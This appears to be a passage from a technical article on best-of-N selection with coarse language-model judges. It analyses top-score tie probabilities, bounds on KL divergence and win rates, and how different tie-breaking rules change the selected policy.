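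According to *The asymptotic probability of a tie for first place*, the chance of a single winner goes to zero as N grows if and only if the scores have an upper limit. A judge with a fixed scale is therefore almost certain to produce ties for the top score when N is large enough, and a finer scale only increases the N required.

The top-tie rate need not rise steadily toward 100% as candidates are added. *An anomaly concerning ties in lotto-like games* (1993) shows that adding players can make a tie less likely in games where the lowest number wins. The same can happen when the highest score wins. If 10% of responses pass a test, the top-tie rate is 82% with two candidates, mostly because both fail. It falls to 61% with ten candidates, because often exactly one passes, and rises to 99% with 64. The paper also proves that the tie rate rises steadily if each number, counting from the winning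 end, is no more likely than the one before it. The three-level judge, with masses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the top score down, satisfies this condition.

Eisenberg and Stengle later studied which distribution of scores makes top ties least likely in *Minimizing the probability of a tie for first place* (1996). On a scale with many levels, the best distribution puts a fraction x^(2/N) of the responses in the lowest fraction x of the scale. For two candidates, this means using all scores equally often. For four, half of the responses should fall in the bottom quarter of the scale and only 13% in the top quarter. For 16, just 3.5% should fall in the top quarter. A judge that follows this pattern uses nearly the whole scale to distinguish among the best responses, whereas language-model judges that crowd their scores near the top do almost the reverse.

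### Scores without an upper limit

A scorer that counts something, such as correct facts in a response, may have no highest possible score. For such scorers, Baryshnikov, Eisenberg and Stengle (1995), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for the existence of the limiting probability*, proved that the probability of a tie for the top score has a limit as N grows if and only if the chance of scoring exactly j, divided by the chance of scoring more than j, goes to zero as j grows. Athreya and Fidkowski (2000), in *Number Theory, Balls in Boxes, and the Asymptotic Uniqueness of Maximal Discrete*, independently rediscovered the result while working on a problem about prime factors, and showed that the probability of a unique winner then approaches one.

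For unbounded scores, therefore, the probability of a tie for first place goes to zero as N grows if very high scores thin out slowly enough. Otherwise, it never converges. *On the asymptotics of discrete order statistics* (Athreya and Sethuraman, 2001) extends the result to ties of any given size. The probability that exactly two candidates share first place, or exactly three, converges under the same condition, and its limit is also zero.

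The number of correct facts might follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. Ottolini (2020), in *Oscillations for Order Statistics of Some Discrete Processes*, shows that the highest of many such counts almost always takes one of two neighboring values. If it takes the lower value with probability a, the chance of a unique winner is about −a·log a. As N increases, a falls from near 1 to near 0, then starts again near 1 with the next pair of values, so the chance of a unique winner keeps swinging between 0 and 1/e (about 37%).

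The oscillation is much smaller when each candidate's score is the number of tosses of a fair coin until the first head. Kirschenhofer and Prodinger (1996), in *The Number of Winners in a Discrete Geometrically Distributed Sample*, derive a formula for the chance of a unique winner. For large N, this chance is near 72%, with small fluctuations that repeat each time N doubles. Athreya and Fidkowski found that these fluctuations appear only in the fourth decimal place.

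In the coin-tossing case, two or more candidates tie for first place about 28% of the time, yet the continuous-score formula is nearly right. For large N, the histogram formula gives a divergence of about log N − 1.04, and the continuous-score formula gives about log N − 1. The error stays near 0.04 nats because, however large N is, only 1.4 candidates are in first place on average. The top-tie rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the error. Occasional ties between two or three candidates add little error, but on a bounded scale the number of tied candidates grows in proportion to N, and the error grows without limit.

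## Upper and lower bounds on the true divergence

The histogram formula is exact, but it requires random tie-breaking and the judge's score distribution on the prompt. Often less is known, because a paper may report only N or only a tie rate, and a selection program may break ties by an undocumented rule. We can still bound the divergence in these cases. The most useful upper bound is the continuous-score formula, which never gives a value below the true divergence.

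### Why the formula is never too low

Beirami and colleagues prove that, for every N and every prompt,

divergence ≤ log N − (N−1)/N

Because the bound holds for each prompt, it also holds for an average over prompts. The proof assumes that the model has finitely many possible responses and that no two of them have the same reward. The paper calls these assumptions "fairly non-restrictive". That is true of the first, but the second is false whenever a judge has ten possible scores and the model has more than ten possible responses. The proof still works if we replace individual responses with score levels.

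We can lay the score levels end to end on a line from 0 to 1, lowest first, giving level k the length p_k. A uniformly random point then lands on level k with probability p_k. Best-of-N selection amounts to drawing N such points and keeping the one furthest to the right, whose position u has density N·u^(N−1). The judge from the last section gives 3, 4 and 5 points with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so its 5-point level runs from 0.4 to 1. With four candidates, the density rises from 0.26 at the left end of that level to 4 at the right end.

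If every point on the line had its own score, the divergence would equal the continuous-score formula, which is the integral of x·log x, where x is the density at each point. But with random tie-breaking, selection multiplies the probability of every 5-point response by the same factor, 1.62, which is the average density over the level. Because x·log x is convex, applying it to an average gives less than averaging its values. Each level therefore adds no more to the divergence than its stretch of the line adds to the formula.

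The same argument gives the exact error:

formula − divergence = Σ_k q_k·D_k

Here D_k is the KL divergence between the distribution of the winning point's position within level k and the uniform distribution on that level. The formula is too high because it includes the effect of ranking responses that the judge left tied.

### A proof with hidden exponential scores

Mroueh considers the assumption of distinct rewards unrealistic and gives a proof that doesn't need it. In the proof, each candidate has a hidden number, drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1, that alone determines its score. For the three-level judge, a hidden number below 0.105 gives 3 points, one between 0.105 and 0.511 gives 4, and a higher one gives 5. These cut-offs reproduce the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A higher hidden number never gives a lower score, so the highest of the N scores comes from the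 highest of the N hidden numbers.

Because the exponential distribution has no ties, substituting u = 1 − e^(−x) in the integral shows that the divergence between the highest hidden number and a single one is log N − (N−1)/N. Converting hidden numbers into scores discards information and applies the same procedure to both quantities, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The score-level divergence is therefore at most log N − (N−1)/N.

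A second use of the data-processing inequality extends the bound from scores to responses. For this step, Mroueh assumes that a single random procedure, given only a score, can produce a response with the right distribution under both policies. This means that selection must leave the relative probabilities of responses with the same score unchanged. Random tie-breaking meets this condition because, as the tie-counting argument of Choi and colleagues shows, the other N−1 samples affect all responses with the same score equally.

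Mroueh states this last step as an inequality, but by the chain rule it is an equality for a judge with fixed scores. All of the formula's error then comes from turning hidden numbers into scores.

### When the formula is exact

For N ≥ 2 with random tie-breaking, the formula is exact if and only if no single score has positive probability. If a score has positive probability, the density N·u^(N−1) varies across its level, so D_k is positive and the formula overstates the true divergence.

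Equality therefore does not require two of the conditions that Mroueh gives, distinct scores and a strictly increasing score distribution. A gap in the range of scores does not affect equality, because selection depends only on their order. Two responses may also share a score if that score has probability zero.

### Bounding the error with the tie rate

How large can the error be? Beirami and colleagues show that each interval on the line adds at most 2N(N−1) times its squared length. When the intervals are score levels, the squared lengths add up to the pairwise tie rate, so

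formula − divergence ≤ 2N(N−1) × pairwise tie rate

The paper states this bound for individual responses and writes the sum of squares in terms of the Rényi entropy of order 2, a variant of ordinary entropy. Gondara and colleagues point out that the exponential of this entropy equals their effective number of score levels, which is one divided by the tie rate. The error is therefore at most 2N(N−1) divided by this effective number.

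This bound is too loose to be useful for today's judges. In Landesberg's test with four candidates, GPT-5 tied on about 67% of pairs, which gives a bound of 16 nats. But the error can't exceed the formula's own value, 0.636 nats, because a divergence is never negative. The 0–100 judges that Gondara and colleagues tested had 7.0 to 9.9 effective levels, which gives a bound of 2.4 to 3.4 nats, still several times the formula's value. At N = 4, the bound is smaller than the formula's value only if the tie rate is below 2.7%.

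The requirement becomes stricter as N grows. To guarantee an error below 0.01 nats at N = 16, the tie rate must be below about 0.00002, or one tie in 48,000 pairs.

A high tie rate does not always mean a large error. If a judge uses twenty scores equally often, 5% of pairs tie, and the bound at N = 16 is 24 nats, but the true error is 0.026 nats. When scores are used equally often, doubling their number cuts the true error to roughly a quarter but only halves the bound. About 33 equally used scores bring the true error at N = 16 below 0.01 nats, although 3% of pairs still tie.

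### Counting the tied winners

The number of candidates tied for first place, M, gives a much better bound. Within the winning level, the tied candidates correspond to M independent, uniformly random points, and the selected point is the rightmost one. This is best-of-M selection without ties, so for a given M, the divergence of the selected point's distribution from uniform is log M − (M−1)/M.

M varies from one selection to the next, so the position of the winning point follows a mixture of these distributions. KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence of a mixture is at most the average of the divergences of its parts. Averaging over all selections gives

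formula − divergence ≤ E[log M − (M−1)/M]

A selection with a single winner adds nothing to the right-hand side, a two-way tie adds 0.193 nats, and a four-way tie adds 0.636 nats. If every candidate always gets the same score, M equals N and the bound equals the whole formula, which is correct because the true divergence is then zero.

For the three-level judge with 16 candidates, the average is 1.348 nats, and the true error is 1.324. The bound from the pairwise tie rate is 221.

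### A lower bound on the error

Every level adds a positive amount to the error, so the top level alone gives a lower bound. Beirami and colleagues derive it for the probability of the single best response. With the top-score mass in its place, it reads

formula − divergence ≥ Q·[log(N·p_top/Q) − (N−1)/N] − (N−1)·(1−p_top)^N·log(1−p_top)

where Q = 1 − (1−p_top)^N is the chance that at least one candidate gets the top score.

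With p_top = 0.6 and N = 16, Q is almost exactly 1, the last term is negligible, and the bound is log 9.6 − 0.9375 = 1.324 nats. For this judge, the histogram formula gives a divergence of 0.511 nats and the continuous-score formula gives 1.835, so the true error is also 1.324 nats. The bound matches the error because the winner nearly always has the top score, so the lower levels contribute almost nothing.

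The substitution of p_top matters. A model may write a particular long answer with a probability so small that the original bound is practically zero, even if most of its answers get the top score. Beirami and colleagues found large errors mainly for prompts with short, predictable answers. They sampled responses from Gemma 9B, a small Google model, and for "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at about 20 candidates. In that experiment, repeated responses caused the error. (In another of their experiments, the reward was the negative length of the response, which different responses can share, so the assumption of distinct rewards was doubtful there too.)

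The next table compares the bounds for three score distributions at N = 16, where the formula gives 1.835 nats. All errors are in nats.

| Score distribution | Pairwise tie rate | Lower bound, from p_top | True error | Upper bound, from tied winners | Upper bound, from tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty scores, used equally | 5% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 24 |
| Scores 6–10, with 5% at the top | 32% | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 154 |
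| Scores 3–5, with 60% at the top | 46% | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 221 |

The lower bound is weak for the judge that gives scores from 6 to 10, because 44% of the winners score 9 and most of the error comes from ties among them. With 64 candidates, nearly all winners score 10, and the lower bound rises to 0.33 nats, while the true error is 0.41 nats.

For large N, the error approaches log(N·p_top) − 1.

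### Bounds for any tie-breaking rule

Instead of breaking ties at random, a program might pick the longer response or ask a second judge. If the tie-breaking rule puts all responses in a strict order, Beirami and colleagues' theorem still applies, because that order can replace the rewards. But a second judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then neither their proof nor Mroueh's covers the selection.

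A more general bound does. For a judge that always gives a response the same score, and for any way of breaking ties,

Σ_k q_k·log(q_k/p_k) ≤ divergence ≤ log N − (N−1)/N

There seems to be no published statement of the whole bound, but the proof is short.

The left-hand side is the score-level divergence. The winner's score distribution doesn't depend on how ties are broken, and by the data-processing inequality, mapping responses to scores can't increase the divergence. The true divergence is therefore at least the histogram formula's value. Random tie-breaking attains this value, so it gives the smallest divergence of any tie-breaking rule.

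The right-hand side holds for any rule that picks one of N independent samples, with or without a judge. Take any set A of responses, and let a be the chance that a single sample falls in it. The selected response can be in A only if at least one of the N candidates is, so

chance of selecting from A ≤ 1 − (1−a)^N

For example, if 1% of a model's recipes would make people ill, no rule for choosing among 16 of them can pick such a recipe more than 14.9% of the time. Best-of-N selection without ties reaches this limit for the highest-ranked responses, since the winner is in the top fraction a with probability exactly 1 − (1−a)^N.

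If we sort the responses by how much the rule raises their probability, starting with the largest increase, any top portion of the list is selected no more often than the same share of top-ranked responses in best-of-N selection without ties. This means that the density ratios for selection without ties *majorize* those for the rule. Both sets of ratios average 1, so the average of any convex function is at least as large for selection without ties. The KL divergence is the average of the convex function x·log x over the reference policy, where x is the density ratio. No rule can therefore have a larger divergence than best-of-N selection without ties, which has exactly log N − (N−1)/N.

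(A single response may have positive probability, in which case the list moves in jumps. The bound still holds between them, because a straight line between two points on or below the concave curve 1 − (1−a)^N stays below the curve.)

The closest published work starts from the same setting. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) defines a selection rule as any choice of one of N independent samples, which may depend on the samples in any way, and studies how many samples such a rule needs to imitate a given target distribution. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) applies that framework to language models and uses the fact that best-of-N selection makes no response more than N times as likely. That fact alone shows only that the divergence is at most log N. The set-by-set argument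 lowers this bound by (N−1)/N, which is nearly one nat for large N.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also arrive at log N, by way of soft best-of-N selection. This method picks a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to e^(β·score). For scores between 0 and R, they prove that the divergence is at most

log(N/(1 + (N−1)·e^(−βR)))

As β grows, soft selection turns into ordinary best-of-N selection and the bound approaches log N. Since soft selection also picks one of N independent samples, log N − (N−1)/N is an upper bound for every β. It is tighter than the β-dependent bound when β is large, but looser when β is small and selection is nearly random.

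For the three-level judge, the two-sided bound leaves a wide range.

| N | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.409 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.511 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 0.511 | 3.175 |

Random tie-breaking attains the lower bound, and breaking ties with a second scorer that never gives two responses the same score attains the upper bound. So if a team reports using this judge with N = 64 but doesn't state its tie-breaking rule, the divergence is uncertain by a factor of six.

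The lower bound holds only if a given response always gets the same score. Suppose a judge instead scores each response by rolling a die. With four candidates, the score-level divergence is 0.616 nats, but the true divergence is zero because selection is random. The upper bound also holds for a noisy judge because its proof does not use scores.

The upper bound requires N to be fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover rewind-and-repeat. In the earlier example, rewind-and-repeat took 20 draws on average and had a divergence of 2.996 nats, while the formula gives 2.046 nats for N = 20. The bound also doesn't apply if the model sees its earlier candidates when it writes the next one, or if it merges several candidates into a new answer.

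When a paper reports only average scores, a cruder lower bound is available. Aminian and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to changes in probability, to limit how much selection can raise an average reward. Their limit implies that if scores span a range R and selection raises their average by Δ, the divergence is at least 2(Δ/R)². For the three-level judge at large N, the average rises from 4.5 to 5 on a range of 2, so the divergence is at least 0.125 nats, compared with a true value of 0.511 nats under random tie-breaking.

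### Win rates under ties

Researchers often plot the divergence against the *win rate*, the chance that the selected response scores higher than a fresh response from the reference policy, with a tie counted as half a win. A winner at level k beats a fresh response with probability F_{k−1} and ties with probability p_k, so

win rate = Σ_k q_k·(F_{k−1} + F_k)/2

Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate is at most N/(N+1). Suppose we draw N+1 responses and set one aside as the opponent. Without ties, each is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(N+1).

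Ties lower the win rate. If the judge could rank tied responses, the selected response would be the best of the tied candidates, and with at least two of them it would beat a tied opponent more than half the time. A judge that can't rank them counts a tie with the opponent as only half a win.

As N grows, the winner almost always has the top score. It then beats every opponent with a lower score and ties with the rest, so

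win rate → 1 − p_top/2

Sriraman and Block find the same value, with M = 1/p_top, for a policy that samples from the top 1/M of responses. This policy has a win rate of 1 − 1/(2M).

| N | N/(N+1) | Scores 6–10 | Scores 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 64.6% | 62.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 76.5% | 68.8% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 89.8% | 70.0% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 96.8% | 70.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 97.5% | 70.0% |

If a judge gives most responses the top score, the win rate can't be high at any N. GPT-5-mini gives 78.9% of responses the maximum score on the 0–5 scale. On a prompt with that share of top scores, the win rate never exceeds 61%, even if the selected responses are much better than the rest.

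Beirami and colleagues also bound how far the win rate falls short of N/(N+1). Applied to score levels, this bound is (N−1)/2 times the pairwise tie rate. It is much tighter than their bound for the divergence, but still uninformative for many judges. At N = 4, the shortfall can't exceed 30 percentage points, because selection never pushes the win rate below 50%, and the bound reaches 30 points at a tie rate of 20%.

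The tie-breaking rule can change the divergence but not the win rate, which depends only on scores. With the three-level judge and 64 candidates, changing the rule can raise the divergence from 0.511 to 3.175 nats while the win rate stays at 70%. The extra divergence may still improve the responses in ways this judge's scores don't measure.

Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves of win rate against the formula are conservative, because the true divergence is never higher than the plotted one. Ties reduce the divergence, but they reduce the win rate so much that selection gains less win rate per nat. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that reaching a win rate of N/(N+1) always takes at least the divergence that the formula gives for that N, including fractional values of N. For a win rate of 70%, the conjectured minimum is 0.276 nats, but the three-level judge needs 0.511.

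### Chi-squared divergence

Some analyses of best-of-N selection use the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (x − 1)² over the reference policy, where x is again the density ratio. It gives more weight than KL divergence to responses whose probability rises sharply. Mroueh derives the bound

chi-squared divergence ≤ (N−1)²/(2N−1)

which is roughly N/2 for large N. The derivation treats the map from hidden numbers to scores as one-to-one. That is wrong for discrete scores, but the bound survives, since the data-processing inequality doesn't need a one-to-one map. The majorization argument extends it to every rule that picks one of N independent samples, because (x − 1)² is convex.

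Under random tie-breaking, the chi-squared divergence approaches 1/p_top − 1 as N grows. This agrees with a result of Aminian and colleagues on coverage, which equals the chi-squared divergence plus one. As exponential reweighting by score gets stronger, it approaches a limiting policy, and they show that this policy has coverage 1/p_top. Best-of-N selection with random tie-breaking approaches the same policy as N grows.

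The chi-squared divergence also limits how far selection can shift the average of any quantity, such as length or true quality. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift is at most the square root of the divergence, measured in the quantity's standard deviations under the reference policy. At N = 64, Mroueh's bound on the divergence is 31.3, which allows a shift of up to 5.6 standard deviations. For the three-level judge with random tie-breaking, the divergence never exceeds 0.67, however many candidates the model writes, so no average can shift by more than 0.82 standard deviations.

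## How the tie-breaking rule changes the selected policy

When several candidates share the highest score, something other than the score decides which one the user sees. That choice cannot change the winner's score, but it can change the divergence several times over. The chain rule for KL divergence separates the two parts:

divergence = Σ_k q_k·log(q_k/p_k) + Σ_k q_k·W_k

The first sum is the score-level divergence, which is the same for every tie-breaking rule. In the second sum, W_k is the KL divergence between the winners that score k and the reference policy's responses that score k. Under random tie-breaking, every W_k is zero. Breaking ties by a strict order over responses raises the total to the value given by the continuous-score formula, if no single response is likely.

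Suppose a judge passes 80% of responses and fails the rest, and the program draws 16 candidates. All 16 fail about seven times in a trillion selections, so the winner almost always passes, and the score-level divergence is log(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats. On average, 12.8 candidates tie for first place. If the program chooses among them at random, the total divergence is 0.223 nats. If it returns the longest of them, the judge's scores are the same, but the second sum adds 1.612 nats, for a total of about 1.835. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because two responses can have the same length.)

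| N | Winners that pass | Divergence, random choice (nats) | Divergence, longest response (nats) | Winners among the longest tenth of passing responses, longest-response rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.193 | 15% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.213 | 0.636 | 28% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 0.223 | 1.835 | 74% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 0.223 | 3.175 | 99.5% |

Under random choice, the share in the last column never exceeds 10%. Adding candidates beyond four raises the pass rate by almost nothing, but the longest-response rule keeps selecting longer answers. This can do harm that the scores don't measure. If the longest 1% of passing responses are padded with invented references, the longest-response rule with 16 candidates returns one of them 12% of the time, compared with 1% under random choice.

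### First in the list

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a judge that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100. If several responses share the highest score, the program keeps the one the model generated first. This gives exactly the same policy as choosing randomly among the tied responses.

Choosing between tied responses by position, like tossing a coin, uses no information about them beyond their scores. The candidates are independent draws from one policy, so swapping their positions does not change their joint probability. Schweisthal and colleagues use this symmetry, called exchangeability, in their proof.

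The same argument applies to any rule that uses only scores and positions. Returning the last tied candidate also gives the random policy, and so does a sorting routine that leaves tied items in an arbitrary order.

If the program removes repeated responses before selection, taking the first tied candidate is a little safer than choosing at random, because removing later copies does not change which candidate comes first. Suppose the tied candidates are "Paris", "Paris", "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". A random choice among all four returns "Paris" 75% of the time. After the program removes the copies, a random choice returns it only 50% of the time, and the histogram formula no longer describes the policy.

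The equivalence fails when the list order depends on the text of the responses. If a generation library returns its samples sorted by likelihood, the first tied candidate is the most likely one. If the model generates all candidates in parallel and the program adds each one to the list when it is complete, short responses come first.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes a method in which completion time also affects which answer is selected. The model writes several solutions at once, a verifier scores their intermediate answers, and generation stops as soon as one score passes a threshold. The method returns the answer that triggered the stop, so it favors lines of reasoning that reach a high-scoring answer early. That preference may be useful, but it makes completion time a selection criterion in addition to the score.

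In web search, the order of the list is meant to be informative. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) tests models that re-sort up to 100 passages from a first search stage. On two datasets, one model gave only four or five different scores to the 100 passages for a query. On one of them, a collection of scientific claims called SciFact, its top ten matched the first stage's top ten for 32% of queries. On Touché-2020, where the keyword-matching method BM25 beat every other system, breaking a model's ties at random lowered its result from 0.346 to 0.279.

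The paper recommends keeping tied passages in their first-stage order. This makes sense for search because the first stage has already ranked the passages. Independent draws from a language model have no such ranking, so breaking ties by draw order neither helps nor hurts best-of-N selection.

### A fixed order over all responses

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) breaks ties between rewards by putting all possible responses in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and choosing the later of two tied responses.

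Each response then has its own rank, and the histogram formula applies with single responses in place of score levels. If no response has a probability above δ, a bound proved by Beirami and colleagues implies that the divergence is at most 2N(N−1)δ below the continuous-score formula. With 16 candidates and a δ of one in a million, the gap is at most 0.0005 nats, so the continuous-score formula is nearly exact no matter how few distinct scores the judge gives.

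In the 80% example, breaking ties alphabetically therefore produces as much KL divergence from the base policy as picking the longest response, and the extra 1.612 nats come from selecting for something irrelevant. Suppose the prompt is a yes-or-no question, the judge passes any well-argued answer, and half of the passing answers begin with "No" and half with "Yes". Random tie-breaking preserves the even split. Alphabetical order returns a "Yes" whenever at least one of the 16 candidates is a passing "Yes", which happens 99.97% of the time.

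*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) studies ties in votes among language models and uses random choice as its baseline, because the expected score of a random choice is the mean score of the tied candidates. On a finite set of questions, a fixed rule such as alphabetical order will score somewhat above or below that mean by accident, so a small gain over random choice is weak evidence that a rule picks better candidates.

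A strict order also overstates the benefit of selection on measures based on rank, because it ranks responses that the judge scored equally. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) measures a response's quality by its rank among 960 responses to the same prompt, and gives tied responses the average of their ranks. As with the win rate, a strict order would give the winner N/(N+1) on average, and averaging tied ranks can only lower this. For the judge that passes 80% of responses, the winner of 16 is at the 94th percentile on average with a strict order, and at the 60th with averaged ranks.

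KL divergence counts changes in the probability of individual responses, whether or not those changes follow a pattern that matters to a reader, so some of the extra divergence would go unnoticed. For example, a program could order tied responses by a hash, a fixed function that turns each text into a scrambled number. If responses are individually rare, the divergence is again about 1.835 nats, because the rule makes some passing responses up to 16 times as likely and others almost impossible. But the hash is unrelated to length, tone or correctness, so their averages stay almost exactly where random tie-breaking leaves them. If the program used a new hash for every selection, the divergence would drop back to 0.223 nats.

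### Length and likelihood as second objectives

Unlike alphabetical order, length is often related to quality. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning models, found that choosing the shortest of several sampled responses consistently beat choosing the longest. In one comparison with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the shortest response was right 66.67% of the time and the longest 36.67%. These choices were among all responses, not only tied ones, but the results suggest that reversing a length-based tie-breaking rule could change accuracy considerably. The reversal would not change the judge's scores and would barely change the divergence.

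The value of a length rule depends on the task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a rule that returns the first response whose reasoning stays within a set number of tokens. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, this rule beat a form of majority voting at every budget, though it scored 6–13 points below the paper's own verifier. The rule performed poorly on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

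The tie-breaking rule matters more when the tied responses differ more in quality. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, all tied for the top score. Random choice achieves about 0.74 on average. A second criterion could achieve anything from 0.68 to 0.90, so the extra divergence may be well worth accepting if the criterion can find the 0.90 response.

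On some tasks, the rule has little effect on accuracy. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) selects answers to causal-reasoning questions with a score that has only seven values, so top ties are frequent. The program takes the first tied candidate. The paper also recomputed the accuracy of eight policies with every tie going to the worst available candidate. For seven of them, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. For the policy most sensitive to the tie rule, accuracy varied by 4.3 points across rules, and even the worst-case choice was right 34.1% of the time, against 17.7% for voting. Checking the worst case is a better test than comparing a few plausible rules, because no tie-breaking rule can do worse. But it doesn't show how the rule affects the divergence, since a rule can greatly change the style of the answers without changing how many are right.

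Returning the most likely of the tied responses is generally not a cautious choice by KL divergence, even though it favors what the model usually writes. If no single response is likely, picking the most likely tied candidate gives the same divergence as picking the least likely one, about 1.835 nats in the example, because both rules put the responses in a strict order. The divergences differ only when some responses have substantial probability. Suppose the model gives its most likely passing answer 30% of the time. As N grows, the most-likely rule returns that answer almost every time, so its divergence can't exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.204 nats.

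A tie-breaking rule can also affect later training. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies reward models trained on pairs of responses in which the preferred one won best-of-N selection. If the other response is drawn independently from the reference policy, the reward model learns the logarithm of the factor by which selection changes a response's probability, plus a constant.

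Under random tie-breaking, this gives all passing responses the same reward. Suppose a team instead builds the pairs with the 80% judge, four candidates and the longest-response rule. The longest passing response then gets a reward 1.53 higher than a passing response of median length, which corresponds to a predicted 82% chance of being preferred over it. Because the judge passed both, the reward model favors the longer response entirely because of the tie-breaking rule.

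### Stopping at the first top score

Choosing the first top-scoring candidate gives the same policy as choosing one of them at random, so the program can score each response as it arrives and stop drawing once one gets the highest score on the scale. If none of the N responses gets that score, it returns the first of the highest-scoring candidates. Either way, it returns the response it would have selected from the full set of N.

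The program makes draw number j+1 only if the first j draws all missed the top score, which has probability (1−p_top)^j. Adding these probabilities for j from 0 to N−1 gives

expected number of draws = (1 − (1−p_top)^N)/p_top

| Top-score mass | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 3.7 | 11.2 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
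| 1% | 3.9 | 14.9 | 47.4 | 92.4 |

When 80% of responses get the top score, best-of-16 selection that stops at the first such response takes 1.25 draws on average. This saves 92% of the sampling and judging without changing the policy. The saving falls to 7% when only 1% of responses get the top score.

Unlike rewind-and-repeat, this method always ends. If no answer to a prompt can earn the highest score on the scale, the program uses all N draws and returns what ordinary best-of-N selection would.

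Stopping at a threshold below the highest reachable score saves more draws but changes the policy. The judge from the earlier examples gives scores from 6 to 10, with 30% of responses at 9 and 5% at 10. With a limit of 16 draws, stopping at the first 9 or 10 takes 2.9 draws on average, compared with 11.2 when stopping only at a 10. But only 14% of the selected responses then score 10, compared with 56% under full selection, and the divergence falls from 1.514 to 1.04 nats.

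The same applies to scorers that output decimals. *Inverse Reasoning Models* returns the first answer whose verifier score exceeds a threshold. On Countdown, about two draws per puzzle beat adaptive majority voting at any budget. The threshold turns a fine-grained score into a pass/fail score, so the continuous-score formula no longer applies. The divergence then depends mainly on how many responses pass.

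Early stopping preserves the policy only if the order in which the program considers the candidates does not depend on their content. Suppose a server generates all 16 candidates in parallel at the same speed and returns the first passing response to finish. This selects the shortest passing response, which raises the divergence from 0.223 to about 1.835 nats.

One remedy is to number the candidates before generation starts and accept a passing response only after all lower-numbered candidates have finished and failed. Another is to draw four candidates at a time, wait for all of them to finish, and choose at random among those that pass, drawing four more only if none does. With the 80% judge, the batch method takes 4.01 draws on average and leaves the policy unchanged.

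### Which rules programs and papers use

The tie-breaking rule often depends on how the programmer wrote the line of code that finds the maximum score. The table shows the effects for the 80% judge with N = 16, assuming the list is in the order the samples were drawn unless stated otherwise.

| How the program selects | Which tied response it returns | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Python's max function, with the score as the key | First in the list | 0.223 |
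| The argmax function of NumPy or PyTorch | First in the list | 0.223 |
| Python's sort by ascending score, then the last item | Last in the list | 0.223 |
| Python's max function on pairs of score and text | Last in alphabetical order | about 1.835 |
| Sort by score, then by length | Longest or shortest | about 1.835 |
| First pass to finish among parallel candidates | Shortest | about 1.835 |

A programmer who stores responses in Python as (score, text) pairs and takes the maximum will break ties alphabetically, probably without meaning to. When two scores are equal, Python compares the texts character by character and treats the one that sorts later as larger.

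Several papers that select with coarse scores use a tie-breaking rule from the low end of this range. Landesberg breaks ties at random, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* and *When Many Answers Are Valid* take the first candidate. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also defines best-of-N selection with random tie-breaking and correctly cites the continuous-score formula as an upper bound on the divergence. It adds that letting N grow removes this limit. With a coarse score and random tie-breaking, however, the divergence still cannot exceed −log p_top.

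Theoretical papers more often assume that ties don't occur, with little justification. Beirami and colleagues say the assumption makes their results clearer to present. Pukdee and colleagues state it in their lemmas without giving a separate reason, though they describe their whole setting as a clean theoretical abstraction. Sessa and colleagues assume a strict order "for simplicity" and add in a footnote that any arbitrary strict order can break ties. Amini and colleagues assume in their main text that the maximum is unique or that ties are broken "in a well-defined manner", and give the fixed order in an appendix.

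A strict order makes the proofs hold, as the footnotes say. But it also gives the largest divergence that the judge's scores allow, while the rules that most programs follow give the smallest.

Sessa et al. and Amini et al. both train a model to imitate best-of-N selection, but their training methods don't follow the strict order that their theory permits. Both methods estimate a response's rank by comparing its score with the scores of other samples, so two responses with the same score get the same estimated rank, regardless of alphabetical order. With a coarse judge, the trained model would learn to imitate random tie-breaking.

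Amini and colleagues plot best-of-N selection at the formula's value, which they describe as an upper bound. This probably caused little error in their movie-review experiment, because the reward was a classifier's probability that a review is positive, and such probabilities rarely tie. If a judge gave whole-number scores, the same plot could show best-of-N selection at several times its true distance from the reference policy.

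## Finer scores, repeated scoring and pairwise comparison

Tie-breaking rules apply only after candidates have tied. A team can also make ties rarer by asking the judge for decimal scores, computing an expected score from the judge's token probabilities, averaging several scorings of each response, or having the judge compare responses in pairs.

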